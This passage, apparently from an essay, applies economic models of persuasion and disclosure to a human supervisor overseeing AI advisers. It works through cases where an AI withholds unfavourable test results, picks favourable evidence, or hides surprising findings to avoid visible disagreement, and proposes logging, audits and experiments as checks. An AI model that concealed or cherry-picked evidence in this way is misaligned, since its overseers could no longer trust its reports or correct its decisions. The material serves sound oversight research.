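Collina and colleagues don't consider different priors, but we can derive a condition that makes their proof work without a common one. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the prior of AI number *i*, let *p<sub>S</sub>* be the supervisor's, and let *r<sub>i</sub>*(*y*) = *p<sub>i</sub>*(*y*) ÷ *p<sub>S</sub>*(*y*). This is the AI's prior divided by hers, the inverse of the ratio used for a single sender. Suppose everyone knows everyone's prior and agrees on how likely each observation is in each state, and she considers every state possible. Then

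E*<sub>i</sub>*[*U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*)] = E*<sub>S</sub>*[*r<sub>i</sub>*(*y*) × *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*)]

because multiplying by the ratio replaces her probability for each state with the AI's. Every inequality in step 3 of the proof is now an expectation under her prior, so we can add them up. The rest of the proof goes through if, for every action and state,

|Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *r<sub>i</sub>*(*y*) *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*) + *c*(*y*) − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

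The human's payoff must be close to a weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, each multiplied by the ratio of that AI's prior to hers. The constant can now depend on the state, because the AIs' actions don't change how likely each state is. She then expects at least *V* − 2ε under her own prior.

The vendors' AIs fail this test. Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 20% to each of *y*₁ and *y*₂. The first AI's ratios are 1, 0.2 and 1.8, so its adjusted payoffs from approval are −1, 0.6 and −1.8. The second AI's are −1, −1.8 and 0.6. Their average is −1, −0.6 and −0.6, while her own payoffs are −1, 1 and 1. No other weights bring ε below 0.5, so the theorem guarantees her no more than 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which is less than she can get by refusing everything.

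If the AIs share her values exactly, so that every *U<sub>i</sub>* equals *u*, the condition holds with ε = 0 when the weighted average of their priors equals her prior. Shared values alone are not enough. The AI in the earlier example, with a 1% prior for harm, would rather run no safety test than just one, because it expected the supervisor, who started at 10%, to overreact to a failure. Two such AIs would both withhold a test result, although by her own prior she would be better off hearing it. Competition between them doesn't help her because they agree about everything.

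If one AI instead started at 1% and the other at 19%, their average would be 10%, so the condition would hold and she would learn the result. A developer who wants to use competition as a safeguard therefore needs AIs whose beliefs, as well as aims, err in different directions. Models trained on similar data may not differ in this way.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the hospital case, an AI that shares her values will report the test result if its own prior for harm is above about 2.7%, since it would then also want to block a change that failed the test. A market of two AIs with priors of 1% and 5% would therefore inform her, even though no weighted average of those priors equals her 10%.

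Multiplying payoffs by the ratio also lets us apply most of Gentzkow and Kamenica's results to senders with different priors, because their model allows a sender's payoff to depend on the state in any way. The exception is their result that if two senders' payoffs are exact opposites, and respond to the receiver's beliefs in a sufficiently nonlinear way, every equilibrium reveals everything. This result doesn't carry over because payoffs that were opposite before the adjustment are no longer opposite after it. If the vendors' AIs cared only about the transfer of business, their aims would be completely opposed, but both would still prefer the supervisor not to approve a safe change.

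### Choosing one AI after an evaluation

In a third version of the game, the human studies all the conversation rules and then deals only with the AI that offers her the highest expected payoff. Collina and colleagues compare her to an employer that signs with one provider after a trial period. The other AIs still care about what she does. In every equilibrium she again gets at least *V* − 2ε, but now *V* can be lower than what full information would give her. If she were getting less, any AI could switch to the ideal rule and she would choose that AI. The result would be the same whichever AI switched, so the argument no longer depends on the ideal rule identifying her best action.

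In this version, the supervisor chooses between the AIs using only her own prior, or their trial results if she has enough cases to go by. A good trial could make up for a poor prior on her side. But the proof still adds up the AIs' reasons for not switching, which depend on what each AI expected when it committed to its rule, before the trial began. The repaired condition is therefore needed here too. In the vendor example, an AI that offered to reveal its findings would win the contract but expect to end up 0.24 worse off. Both AIs therefore stay silent, and the supervisor sees two equally useless systems in the trial.

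A fee could help the human. If the chosen AI earned more than 0.24 for the contract, the other AI would offer to reveal what it knew. The model has no such fee, because the AIs care only about her action and the state.

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) also studies a receiver who picks one sender, but replaces the condition on average payoffs with uncertainty about the senders' aims. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two experts almost always wants it adopted but has a small chance of sharing the policymaker's aims. If the policymaker listens to both experts, there is an equilibrium in which he is right only slightly more than half the time, whereas he is always right if he can listen to only one. In general, a receiver who picks one sender learns all he needs in every equilibrium if each sender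 always has some chance of sharing his aims.

This proof uses the common prior in another way. In its first step, a rival imitates the chosen sender so exactly that the rival's message has the same relationship to the receiver's and the rival's interests as the original message had. The rival doesn't know everything the chosen sender knows, so it must use the prior to fill in the rest. If the players disagree about how the senders' interests are related, an imitation that is exact under one player's prior will not be exact under another's.

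The receiver can also commit to how she will act. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) considers two sellers who each know only the quality of their own product. If the buyer makes the best choice given what she hears, honest reporting is an equilibrium for only some priors. If she first commits to a suitable decision rule, which may be partly random, honest reporting is an equilibrium for any prior and she gets the highest possible payoff. The buyer and sellers must still share a prior, because the sellers use it to work out their chances of a sale.

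### Many users

An AI provider usually serves many people at once. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that the protection then depends on whether providers can treat users differently. As in the version with a trial period, each user picks one provider. The providers may have different information, so the benchmark is the best that a perfectly aligned AI could do with their combined information.

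If providers can set a separate conversation rule for each user, every user gets close to that benchmark in every equilibrium. This guarantee requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's payoff to be close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. If every provider must offer the same rule to everyone, the guarantee can fail even when each user's payoff exactly equals such a weighted sum.

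For example, suppose two hospitals have network faults with the same cause, which is equally likely to be any of ten. Fixing the right cause is worth 1 to a hospital, doing nothing is worth 0.2, and a wrong fix is worth 0. Two providers know the cause. The first gets 1/3 if hospital A fixes it and 2/3 if hospital B does nothing, and the second gets the same payoffs with the hospitals swapped. With one rule for everyone, a provider that reveals the cause to one hospital reveals it to both, and its payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3. So both providers stay silent, and each hospital does nothing and gets 0.2. With separate rules, the first provider tells hospital A and the second tells hospital B. Each hospital then gets 1, and each provider gets 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent.

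A single rule for everyone works under a stronger condition, that each provider's payoff is close to a weighted sum of the users' own payoffs. If providers can also reveal everything they know, every user again gets close to the benchmark. Collina and colleagues compared both conditions with survey answers from demographic groups and language models, and the errors were about 40% larger for the stronger condition. The protection is also less stable under a single rule, because a new user whose choices matter to a provider for other reasons can make existing users lose their guarantee. This doesn't happen if each user gets her own rule.

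These theorems also assume a common prior, and dropping that assumption affects each of them differently. With separate rules, the proof adds up the providers' incentives for one user at a time, so we can repair it for each user by multiplying each provider's term by the ratio of its prior to that user's. The users don't have to share a prior with one another.

With a single rule, the result depends on how much the providers know. Suppose a provider knows the true state and its payoff is exactly a weighted sum of the users' payoffs. Revealing the state lets every user take her best action in every state, so the provider expects them to benefit under any prior that rules nothing out. If the provider has only a test result, it may expect, as the AI with the 1% prior did, that the users will misread it, and may then prefer to tell them nothing.

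## Must an AI that cannot lie reveal what it knows?

When an AI designs a test for the hospital supervisor, it commits to showing her the result before it knows what the result will be. An AI may instead already have a result and be deciding whether to show it. Economists call evidence verifiable if the person who has it can withhold it but can't forge it. A test log that the supervisor can check is verifiable, unlike the AI's own statement that a software change is safe.

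Suppose the AI has measured how reliable a change is on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants its supervisor's estimate of that number to be as high as possible. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that the AI will reveal everything that matters to her estimate, even if the score is low. Grossman (1981) made essentially the same argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. The result doesn't require a common prior, but the supervisor must be sure that the AI has evidence.

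### How silence unravels

Suppose the supervisor considers every score equally likely and knows that the AI has one. If the AI showed her only scores above 0.9, she would take silence to mean a score below 0.9 and estimate 0.45. But then any AI with a score above 0.45 would do better to show it. If they all did, silence would lead her to estimate 0.225, and more AIs would want to show their scores. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only an AI with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it.

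The cutoff falls more slowly if the supervisor is more optimistic. Suppose her prior has the density 2*x*, so that a score near 1 is twice as likely as a score near 0.5. The average of all scores below a cutoff is then two thirds of the cutoff instead of half. The cutoff falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.27, but it still approaches 0.

Milgrom's proof concerns a salesman who can make any true report about his data, however vague, and a buyer who buys more when she expects higher quality. The proof doesn't go step by step, and it excludes equilibria in which the buyer ignores the reports. Let *q* be the reliability of the change, *x* the AI's evidence, and E*<sub>S</sub>* the supervisor's expectation.

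1. The AI can always show exactly *x*. So whatever it reports in equilibrium must leave her estimate at least as high: E*<sub>S</sub>*[*q* | *x*] ≤ E*<sub>S</sub>*[*q* | report].
2. Averaged over all the evidence the AI might have, the left side equals E*<sub>S</sub>*[*q*], her estimate before she hears anything. So does the right side.
3. If one quantity is never greater than another and their averages are equal, the two must be equal. Every report therefore leaves her with the estimate she would have reached from the full evidence.

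These expectations are all calculated from the supervisor's prior. The argument does not use the AI's prior, because the AI already knows its evidence and cares only about her estimate. The guarantee therefore holds even when their priors differ.

The AI doesn't need to know the supervisor's prior either, as long as everyone agrees which evidence is better. Milgrom calls one observation more favourable than another if it leads to higher expectations under every prior that leaves some doubt. This is true exactly when, for any two levels of quality, the first observation favours the higher level more strongly than the second does. If the AI's evidence can be ranked this way, and the supervisor responds to a vague report by assuming the AI has the least favourable evidence consistent with it, the AI does best to report its evidence exactly.

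However, her prior must not rule out any possible score. If she is certain that the score is at least 0.5, silence can never bring her estimate below 0.5, so an AI with a score of 0.3 will say nothing. The proof does not cover this case because the averages in step 2 give no weight to scores she has ruled out.

Unravelling also depends on what the AI wants. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies senders who never gain by revealing everything. For example, a buyer who proves exactly how much a product is worth to her lets the seller charge that much. With such senders, and under some further conditions, disclosure can lead to almost any combination of payoffs that an experiment fixed in advance could produce. The seller might learn everything, nothing or something in between.

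The supervisor may also not have time to read all the evidence. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few observations, and there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose the AI has run the hospital test 20 times on the same change, with independent results, and the supervisor can read three of them. A safe change will almost certainly pass at least three times, but a harmful one will too about 32% of the time. Seeing three passes picked by the AI should therefore lower her probability of harm from 10% to only 3.5%. If three results picked at random were all passes, it would fall to about 0.015%, so she would be far too confident if she treated the AI's selection as random.

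### When the AI may have no evidence

Dye (1985) changed one of Milgrom's assumptions by supposing that the sender sometimes has no evidence and can't prove that it has none. An AI with a bad score can then stay silent and pass for an AI with no score. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

The AI shows every score above some threshold, *T*, and hides the rest. At the threshold it must be indifferent, so *T* has to equal the supervisor's estimate after silence. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the equation:

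*T* = [*pμ* + (1 − *p*) ∫₀<sup>*T*</sup> *x f*(*x*) d*x*] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) *F*(*T*)]

Here *p* is the probability that the AI has no evidence, *f* is the density of the supervisor's prior, *μ* is its mean, and *F*(*T*) is the probability it gives to scores below *T*. The right side is a weighted average of two estimates: *μ*, if the AI has nothing, and the average score below *T*, if it is hiding something. Integrating by parts gives a simpler form:

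*p*(*μ* − *T*) = (1 − *p*) ∫₀<sup>*T*</sup> *F*(*x*) d*x*

The table solves this for the supervisor who considers all scores equally likely and for the one with the density 2*x*.

| | Uniform prior | Prior with density 2*x* |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before hearing from the AI | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Equation for *T* if *p* = 1/2 | *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0 | *T*³ + 3*T* − 2 = 0 |
| Threshold if *p* = 1/2 | 0.414 | 0.596 |
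| Threshold if *p* = 1/20 | 0.183 | 0.363 |

The AI hides scores between 0.414 and 0.596 from the optimistic supervisor but would show them to the other one. If the AI has no evidence, the optimistic supervisor falls back on her high prior. Silence therefore hurts the AI less with her, and a score has to be higher before it is worth showing. Smith proves in general that if one prior assigns at least as high a probability as another to exceeding each level of quality, its threshold is at least as high. The threshold is also the lowest estimate that silence could produce under any disclosure policy, so the optimistic supervisor's estimate after silence cannot fall below 0.596.

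Whether she gets less information depends on whose probabilities we use. If all scores are in fact equally common, an AI that has a score will show it to her 40% of the time and to the other supervisor 59% of the time. But she believes high scores are common, so she expects to see it 64% of the time and has no reason to feel badly informed. When the AI is silent, she estimates 0.60, although the true average in those cases is 0.42.

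The relevant *p* is also the supervisor's estimate, so an AI that always has evidence can still hide bad scores if she thinks it often has none. If she assigns even a 5% chance to its having none, it can hide scores below 0.183 or 0.363. A developer could address this by recording every test the AI runs, so that the supervisor knows when there is a result to ask for. When *p* is 0, the unravelling argument applies again, whatever her prior.

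Outside news can also expose concealment. If bad news from another source lowers the estimate that the human forms from the AI's silence, an AI with a middling score may now want to reveal it. If it does, the human will know that it had been withholding the score. Kwon's abstract makes the same point about company managers.

Smith cites research which found that managers publish unfavorable forecasts more often than voluntary disclosure models like this one can explain, and suggests that they may be worried about lawsuits or their reputation. An AI will have similar reasons to disclose bad news only if somebody gives it a reputation to lose or checks what it left out.

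### An adviser with the same goals and a different prior

So far the AI has wanted a high estimate whatever the truth. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) consider an adviser who wants the decision maker to make the right decision but starts from a different prior. The adviser first chooses how hard to look for evidence, then decides whether to disclose what it finds. The adviser and the decision maker know each other's priors.

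In the model, the best decision equals an unknown number, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose the supervisor must decide how many hours to close the network for an upgrade. She expects it to need 10 hours and the AI expects 11. Both priors are normal distributions with a variance of 1. A trial run gives the true number plus an error that also has a variance of 1, so each of them ends up halfway between their own prior estimate and the result, and half of their original disagreement remains whatever the result is. If the trial takes 8 hours, for example, she will plan for 9, and the AI would like her to plan for 9.5.

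Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the AI has a trial result. In the solution to Che and Kartik's equations for this case, she plans for 9.85 hours if the AI says nothing, and the AI withholds results between 7.7 and 9.7 hours. It withholds a result of 8 because she would plan for 9 if she saw it, and 9.85 is closer to the AI's preferred 9.5. It discloses a result of 7 because she would then plan for 8.5, which is closer than 9.85 to the AI's preferred 9. So the AI hides evidence that moderately contradicts its opinion and discloses evidence that strongly contradicts it. Under her prior, the AI hides 37% of the results it obtains.

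The supervisor lowers her plan from 10 hours to 9.85 after silence because she suspects that the AI is hiding a low number. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect. It gives the AI one more reason to find evidence it can show. Its gains from obtaining a result are:

- 0.5 from reducing its own uncertainty, which is all that an AI with the supervisor's prior would gain.
- 0.75 from persuasion. The AI expects her plan to be an hour short without a trial and half an hour short with one, and 1² − 0.5² = 0.75.
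- At least 0.31 from avoiding the inference she draws from silence.

An AI that disagrees with her therefore gains about three times as much from a result as an AI that agrees, and will work harder to get that result. An AI that shared her prior but preferred closures an hour longer than necessary would have no reason to use the trial to persuade her, because it would expect her to choose an hour less than it wanted with or without the trial.

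If the AI's effort is fixed, the supervisor should choose an AI that shares her prior, because such an AI never hides anything. If the AI chooses its effort, Che and Kartik prove that a small enough disagreement is always better for her than none, judged by her own prior. As the disagreement shrinks, the harm from withheld evidence falls faster than the benefit of the extra effort. The advantage of disagreement disappears if she lets the AI set the closure itself, because it then has no one to persuade and its gain from a trial drops back to 0.5.

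This result favors a dissenting AI only where the problem is getting the AI to put in effort. A supervisor who can order the AI to run every useful test, and can check that it did, doesn't need the extra motive that disagreement provides. The result also depends on her decision changing smoothly with her estimate. In the earlier example of a single safety test, her decision was yes or no, and an AI with her values but a different prior preferred not to run the test.

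### Why each side expects the evidence to help its case

In the upgrade example, the AI expects a trial to move the supervisor towards 11 hours, and she expects it to move the AI towards 10. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that this holds generally when there are two states and both sides agree on how likely each result is in each state. The more informative the evidence, the closer each side expects it to bring the other's probability to their own prior.

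The table applies this to the hospital test, with the supervisor starting at a 10% probability of harm and the AI at 1%.

| Evidence to come | Where the AI expects her probability to end up | Where she expects the AI's probability to end up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| One test | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Two tests | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| The truth | 1% | 10% |

Each player expects its own probability to stay the same on average, so each expects more testing to narrow the gap. A particular result can still widen it. For example, one failed test increases the gap from 9 to 42 percentage points.

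The proof uses the fact that one player's posterior determines the other's, through the ratio of their priors. If we plot the human's probability of harm against the AI's, the curve bends downwards, because her prior was higher. More informative evidence spreads the AI's posterior over a wider range without changing its average. This lowers the average height of the curve, so the AI expects her probability to fall. If we instead plot the AI's probability against hers, the curve bends upwards, so she expects the AI's to rise.

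With more than two states, the theorem needs further conditions. A later version, *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020), requires that the ratio of the two priors rise or fall steadily from the lowest state to the highest, and that higher results always point to higher states. The politician's pilot study in the discussion of persuasion broke the second condition because it gave the same result for the best and worst values of the policy. She therefore expected it to move the bureaucrat further from her own opinion.

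### Several sources

The theorem helps explain what happens when the supervisor hears from several AIs. Unlike the AIs in the competitive market, these don't commit to their replies in advance. Each may have evidence about a yes-or-no fact, each wants to push her probability in a known direction, and they all decide simultaneously what to show. Kartik and colleagues assume a common prior, but an AI that has withheld evidence still disagrees with the supervisor because it knows more than she does.

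If showing and hiding evidence are both free, adding a second AI doesn't change what the first one shows, so the supervisor simply gets more evidence. The first AI does best by leaving her with the highest probability it can, because a higher starting point means a higher probability after anything the second AI might report. This holds even without a common prior.

Now suppose that showing evidence takes effort, perhaps because the AI has to turn it into a form that the supervisor can check. Say the first AI's evidence puts the chance that a change is safe at 60%, silence would leave her at 55%, and the effort is as bad for the AI as a five-point drop in her estimate. The AI is then indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If a second AI is also going to report, the first expects that report to move her from 55% towards 60%, say to 57%, even if the first stays silent. Disclosure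 would now gain the first AI only three points, which is too little to justify the effort, so it stays silent. The second AI reasons in the same way, so each reveals less than it would alone. Kartik and colleagues find that the supervisor can end up worse off with two AIs than with one, even if the two want opposite things.

A penalty for hiding evidence has the reverse effect. Suppose auditors sometimes catch concealment, and the expected penalty is worth five points. An AI at 60% is indifferent between revealing and hiding its evidence if silence would leave her at 65%. With a second AI reporting, it expects her belief to fall back towards 60%, so it prefers to reveal. Each AI then reveals more than it would alone, and extra sources always help her. Companies face similar penalties. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing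 to report death and injury claims.

Different priors can break this pattern. Suppose an AI is 90% sure that a change is safe, while its supervisor puts the probability at 1% and would raise it only to 10% after seeing the AI's evidence. If the AI is her only source, it gains nine percentage points by disclosing. Now suppose a second AI will also report the result of a test that safe changes pass 90% of the time and harmful ones 10%. The first AI's expected gain from disclosing rises to 34 points, because it expects a pass, which would raise the supervisor's probability to 50% if she has seen its evidence but only to 8.3% if she hasn't. The second report therefore gives the first AI more reason to disclose, even though the act of disclosing itself reduces its payoff. With a common prior, the supervisor would have agreed with the AI once she saw its evidence, and the second report could not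 have had this effect.

### An AI that avoids visible disagreement

An adviser may also want to avoid an argument. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) studies a sender whose payoff falls as the receiver perceives more disagreement between them. Perceived disagreement is how far apart the receiver expects their estimates would be if both had seen all of the sender's evidence. It therefore measures differences in how they interpret evidence, not in what evidence they have seen.

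The results depend on how sure each side is of its prior. Suppose the supervisor again expects the upgrade to take 10 hours, with a variance of 1, and the AI expects 11 but is less sure, with a variance of 3. The AI then gives a trial result three quarters of the weight in its estimate, while the supervisor gives it half. If the trial takes 9 hours, both estimate 9.5. The gap between their estimates grows by a quarter of an hour for each hour the trial result is above or below 9.

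The AI will therefore disclose results in a range around 9 hours and hide those at both extremes. Che and Kartik's adviser did the opposite, disclosing the extremes. With an even chance that the AI has a result, the range runs from about 5 to 13 hours, and the supervisor expects to miss only 2% of results.

If the AI had instead expected 10.25 hours, the two would have nearly agreed at the start. The range of results it discloses would shrink to between 8.5 and 11 hours, and she would expect to miss 37% of results. When they already disagree by an hour, the disagreement remains if the AI stays silent, so it loses little by showing her a surprising result. When they nearly agree, a surprising result would create a disagreement. Khalmetski and colleagues prove that, in general, a receiver learns more from such a sender if their opinions are further apart, and less if they differ more in confidence.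 But the sender prefers receivers who already agree with it. If both are equally confident, the sender discloses everything, because every result narrows the gap by the same amount.

Khalmetski and colleagues have people and media outlets in mind, but their model plausibly describes some AI systems too. Developers often train AI on people's ratings of its answers. If raters give lower ratings to answers that reveal a difference of opinion, training will favour answers that hide it, whether or not the rater goes on to make a good decision. As in the model, the AI's reward then depends on the disagreement the rater perceives.

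The model fits poorly in other ways. Its sender can't lie and its receiver knows the sender's prior, whereas a chatbot can claim to share the user's opinion. The receiver also works out what the sender might be hiding by staying silent. A rater with a few minutes for each answer may not do this, which would make concealment even easier for an AI. Raters also reward useful and accurate answers, and this could outweigh their dislike of disagreement. Training averages over many raters with different priors, so the AI may learn to avoid whatever is contentious in general instead of what would surprise a particular user.

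An experiment could test the model against the simpler idea that such an AI flatters its users. A flatterer would leave out evidence against the user's opinion. A sender that avoids visible disagreement leaves out surprising evidence in both directions, and if it is more confident than the user, it may even leave out evidence that the user is right. It should also leave out more when it and the user nearly agree. The experimenter could give an AI a file of evidence, vary the opinion the user states, and count what the AI omits.

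## How large a disagreement can a guarantee tolerate, and does evidence shrink it?

No human and AI will have exactly the same prior, so a guarantee that fails whenever their priors differ is of little practical use. A designer needs to know how much a guarantee weakens when the priors differ slightly, and whether seeing enough of the same evidence will bring the human's and the AI's beliefs so close that the remaining difference doesn't matter.

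### A bound for a fixed policy

The total variation distance between two priors is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. With finitely many states, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each state. The hospital supervisor's prior for harm is 10% and the AI's is 1%, so the distance is 0.09.

Suppose the players' policies are fixed, so that what they do in each state doesn't depend on whose prior we use to judge the result. Let *u*(*s*) be the supervisor's payoff in state *s*, *L* her lowest possible payoff, *R* the difference between her highest and lowest payoffs, and *d* the distance between two priors *p* and *q*. Then

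E*<sub>p</sub>*[*u*] − E*<sub>q</sub>*[*u*] = Σ*<sub>s</sub>* (*p*(*s*) − *q*(*s*)) × (*u*(*s*) − *L*) ≤ *R* × *d*

Subtracting *L* makes no difference, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Dropping the states where *p*(*s*) is smaller than *q*(*s*) cannot make the sum smaller. In the remaining states, *u*(*s*) − *L* is at most *R*, and the gaps between the probabilities add up to *d*.

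If the supervisor approves every software change, her payoff is 1 or −4, so *R* is 5 and the bound is 0.45. Her expected payoff is 0.5 under her prior and 0.95 under the AI's, a difference exactly equal to the bound. If she approves only changes that pass the test, her expected payoffs are 0.77 and 0.89, and the difference of 0.12 is well within the bound.

By this bound, if she expects at least *V* under her own prior, her average payoff under the true frequencies is at least *V* − *R* × *d*, where *d* is now the distance between her prior and those frequencies.

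### When a player responds to the other's beliefs

The bound compares one policy under two priors, so it doesn't show whether the players would still choose that policy if one of the priors changed. The prosecutor's best investigation stopped working when the judge's prior was 29% instead of 30%, a distance of only 0.01, although the judge lost almost nothing. A small difference in priors can therefore abruptly change what one player does and what the other gets. This is a problem for any guarantee about an AI's behaviour, as opposed to the human's payoff.

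If the AI shares the supervisor's values, then by her own prior she loses at most 2*Rd* by letting it choose the policy. Switching between her prior and the AI's changes the value of each one's favourite policy by at most *Rd*. The AI's favourite is at least as good as hers under the AI's prior, so under her prior it can be worse by at most the sum of those two changes.

The same reasoning gives the competition theorem of Collina and colleagues a tolerance for disagreement. In that theorem, each AI's reason for not switching to an honest rule is an inequality between two expectations under its own prior. Rewriting both expectations under the supervisor's prior weakens the inequality by at most 2*Rd*, where *R* is now the range of the AIs' payoffs and *d* is the largest distance between any AI's prior and hers. Her guarantee becomes *V* − 2ε − 2*Rd*. In the example with two vendors, *V* was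 0.4, ε was 0 and *R* was 4, so the guarantee beats refusing everything as long as *d* is below 0.05. In fact, both AIs stay silent only if *d* is above 0.10, and in the example it was 0.16.

A small distance between priors also doesn't ensure a small distance between posteriors. Suppose the supervisor puts the chance that a change is harmful at 1 in 1,000 and the AI puts it at 1 in 10,000, a distance of 0.0009. They then receive a warning that is 1,000 times as likely if the change is harmful. Her probability rises to 50% and the AI's to 9%, so she would block the change and the AI would approve it. They disagree about what to do only after such a warning, and both expect one at most about twice in 1,000 changes, which is why their expected payoffs were so close beforehand.

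Players can even agree about a question and then disagree about it after seeing the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two people who assign some event probabilities of 10% and 90%. Both give a 50% chance that this event and a fair coin will "match", meaning that the event happens and the coin lands heads, or neither. Once they see the coin land heads, their probabilities of a match become 10% and 90%. The overall distance between their priors was 0.8 from the start, but asking only about the match would not have revealed it.

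### How far apart can commonly known beliefs be?

Aumann's theorem assumes that players have identical priors. *Almost common priors* (Hellman, 2013) extends it to priors that are only close. For two players, the prior distance δ is the smallest total variation distance between a prior that fits one player's present beliefs and a prior that fits the other's. If both players' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities differ by at most δ. If a bet's payments vary by no more than 2, it can't be common knowledge that both players expect to gain more than δ from it.

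The earlier example about rain shows how this works. One person knew whether it was raining, and the other put the probability at either 40% or 50%. The closest priors that fit their beliefs are:

| State | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A: rain, second person says 40% | 5/22 | 4/22 |
| B: rain, second person says 50% | 5/22 | 6/22 |
| C: no rain, second person says 40% | 6/22 | 6/22 |
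| D: no rain, second person says 50% | 6/22 | 6/22 |

These are 1/22 apart, so δ is about 0.045. The ticket they traded paid between 0 and 0.22, and each expected to gain 0.005. If we scale it up until its payments vary by 2, each expects to gain 0.045, and no other bet whose payments vary by 2 would give both of them a higher expected gain.

Gains grow with the stakes, so the limit matters only if the stakes are bounded. Hellman notes that with a δ below one in a billion, two people might have to risk billions of dollars for each to expect to gain more than a few pennies. Most people would never make such a bet, but an AI whose decisions could cause a catastrophe may face stakes that large even if no one proposes a bet.

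Prior distance, δ, depends on the players' current beliefs rather than their starting priors. In one of Hellman's examples, two players start with priors that are 0.19 apart over eight states. One then learns which of three groups contains the true state, and the other learns which of two groups does. Their new beliefs both fit a prior that makes all eight states equally likely, so δ is 0 and they can't have a commonly known disagreement. The distance between starting priors, which Nayebi used in a bound on communication, can overstate how much disagreement remains.

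Prior distance can also understate the disagreement. Hellman proves that it never increases as the players learn more, but this holds only for the distance calculated over all states together. In the hospital, that distance falls from 0.09 to 0.011 when both players see the test result, because the closest pair of priors puts all its weight on changes that pass. Yet if this change fails, the distance between the players' beliefs about it is 0.42.

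### When opinions merge

Shared evidence can eventually bring very different priors together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two Bayesians watch the same endless stream of data, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, their forecasts will converge. More exactly, each is certain that the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future will shrink to zero.

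QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that the condition applies in each direction separately. If the supervisor rules out nothing that the AI considers possible, the AI is certain that their beliefs will merge. She can be certain of this too only if the AI also rules out nothing that she considers possible.

The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two players assigned to the data so far. Under the condition, this ratio converges to a positive number. Once it has, neither player can expect future data to favour one of them over the other, so their forecasts must be nearly the same.

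The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the supervisor is certain that 10% of changes are harmful, the AI is certain that 1% are, and both treat the changes as independent. Both give every finite record of results a positive probability, but each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency the other expects, so their forecasts never change. Nielsen and Stewart object that the condition assumes a good deal of initial agreement, which rationality doesn't require. When there are uncountably many possibilities, no prior can give all of them a positive probability.

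*Convergence of opinions* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about what either forecaster thinks is possible. It proves that if two forecasters' predictions don't converge, someone can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against their forecasts.

Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but the total variation distance between their forecasts of all future tosses is still 0.23. That distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so reaching 0.05 would take about 14,000 tosses.

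### The gap in the odds never closes

As in the first hospital example, shared evidence never changes the ratio between two players' odds, but it can bring their probabilities close together. Suppose the AI's odds that a new system is safe are 99 to 1 and the supervisor's are 1 to 99. The system is in fact safe, and each observation they share is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe.

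| Shared observations | Supervisor's probability of safety | AI's probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 99.992% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 99.999% |
| 11 | 95.4% | 99.9995% |

The gap between the probabilities shrinks from 98 percentage points to less than 5, but the AI's odds stay 9,801 times hers, so the difference between their log odds is constant.

In practice, some observations will be misleading. If each observation is correct two thirds of the time, it will take about 33 observations on average for the correct ones to outnumber the misleading ones by 11.

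Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the decision. At 95%, the supervisor would approve an action that requires an 80% chance of safety, as would the AI. But suppose a failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as a success would do good, so that approval requires odds of at least 1,000 to 1. The AI would approve after four observations and the supervisor after 17. However strict the requirement, she needs about 13 more observations than the AI.

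### Learning to predict another player

The merging theorem also applies to games, where the data are the other players' moves. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat the same game endlessly and begin with their own beliefs about each other's strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players use, each player eventually predicts the course of play accurately. Each also chooses its best reply to what it predicts, so play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or start with the same beliefs.

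A simple way to meet the condition is for each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning they assign positive probability to the others' actual strategies. This is difficult because the players reason about each other. A supervisor might consider every AI strategy on a long list, but the AI's best response to her might not be on it. According to a forum post, *Fixed points in mortal population games*, the requirement is very strict and learning fails without it.

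*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows how to meet the requirement for a large class of strategies. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Players with access to one can consider a class of strategies that includes best responses to beliefs about that class. This proves that suitable beliefs exist, but not that a real supervisor or AI has them.

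### When the two sides read the evidence differently

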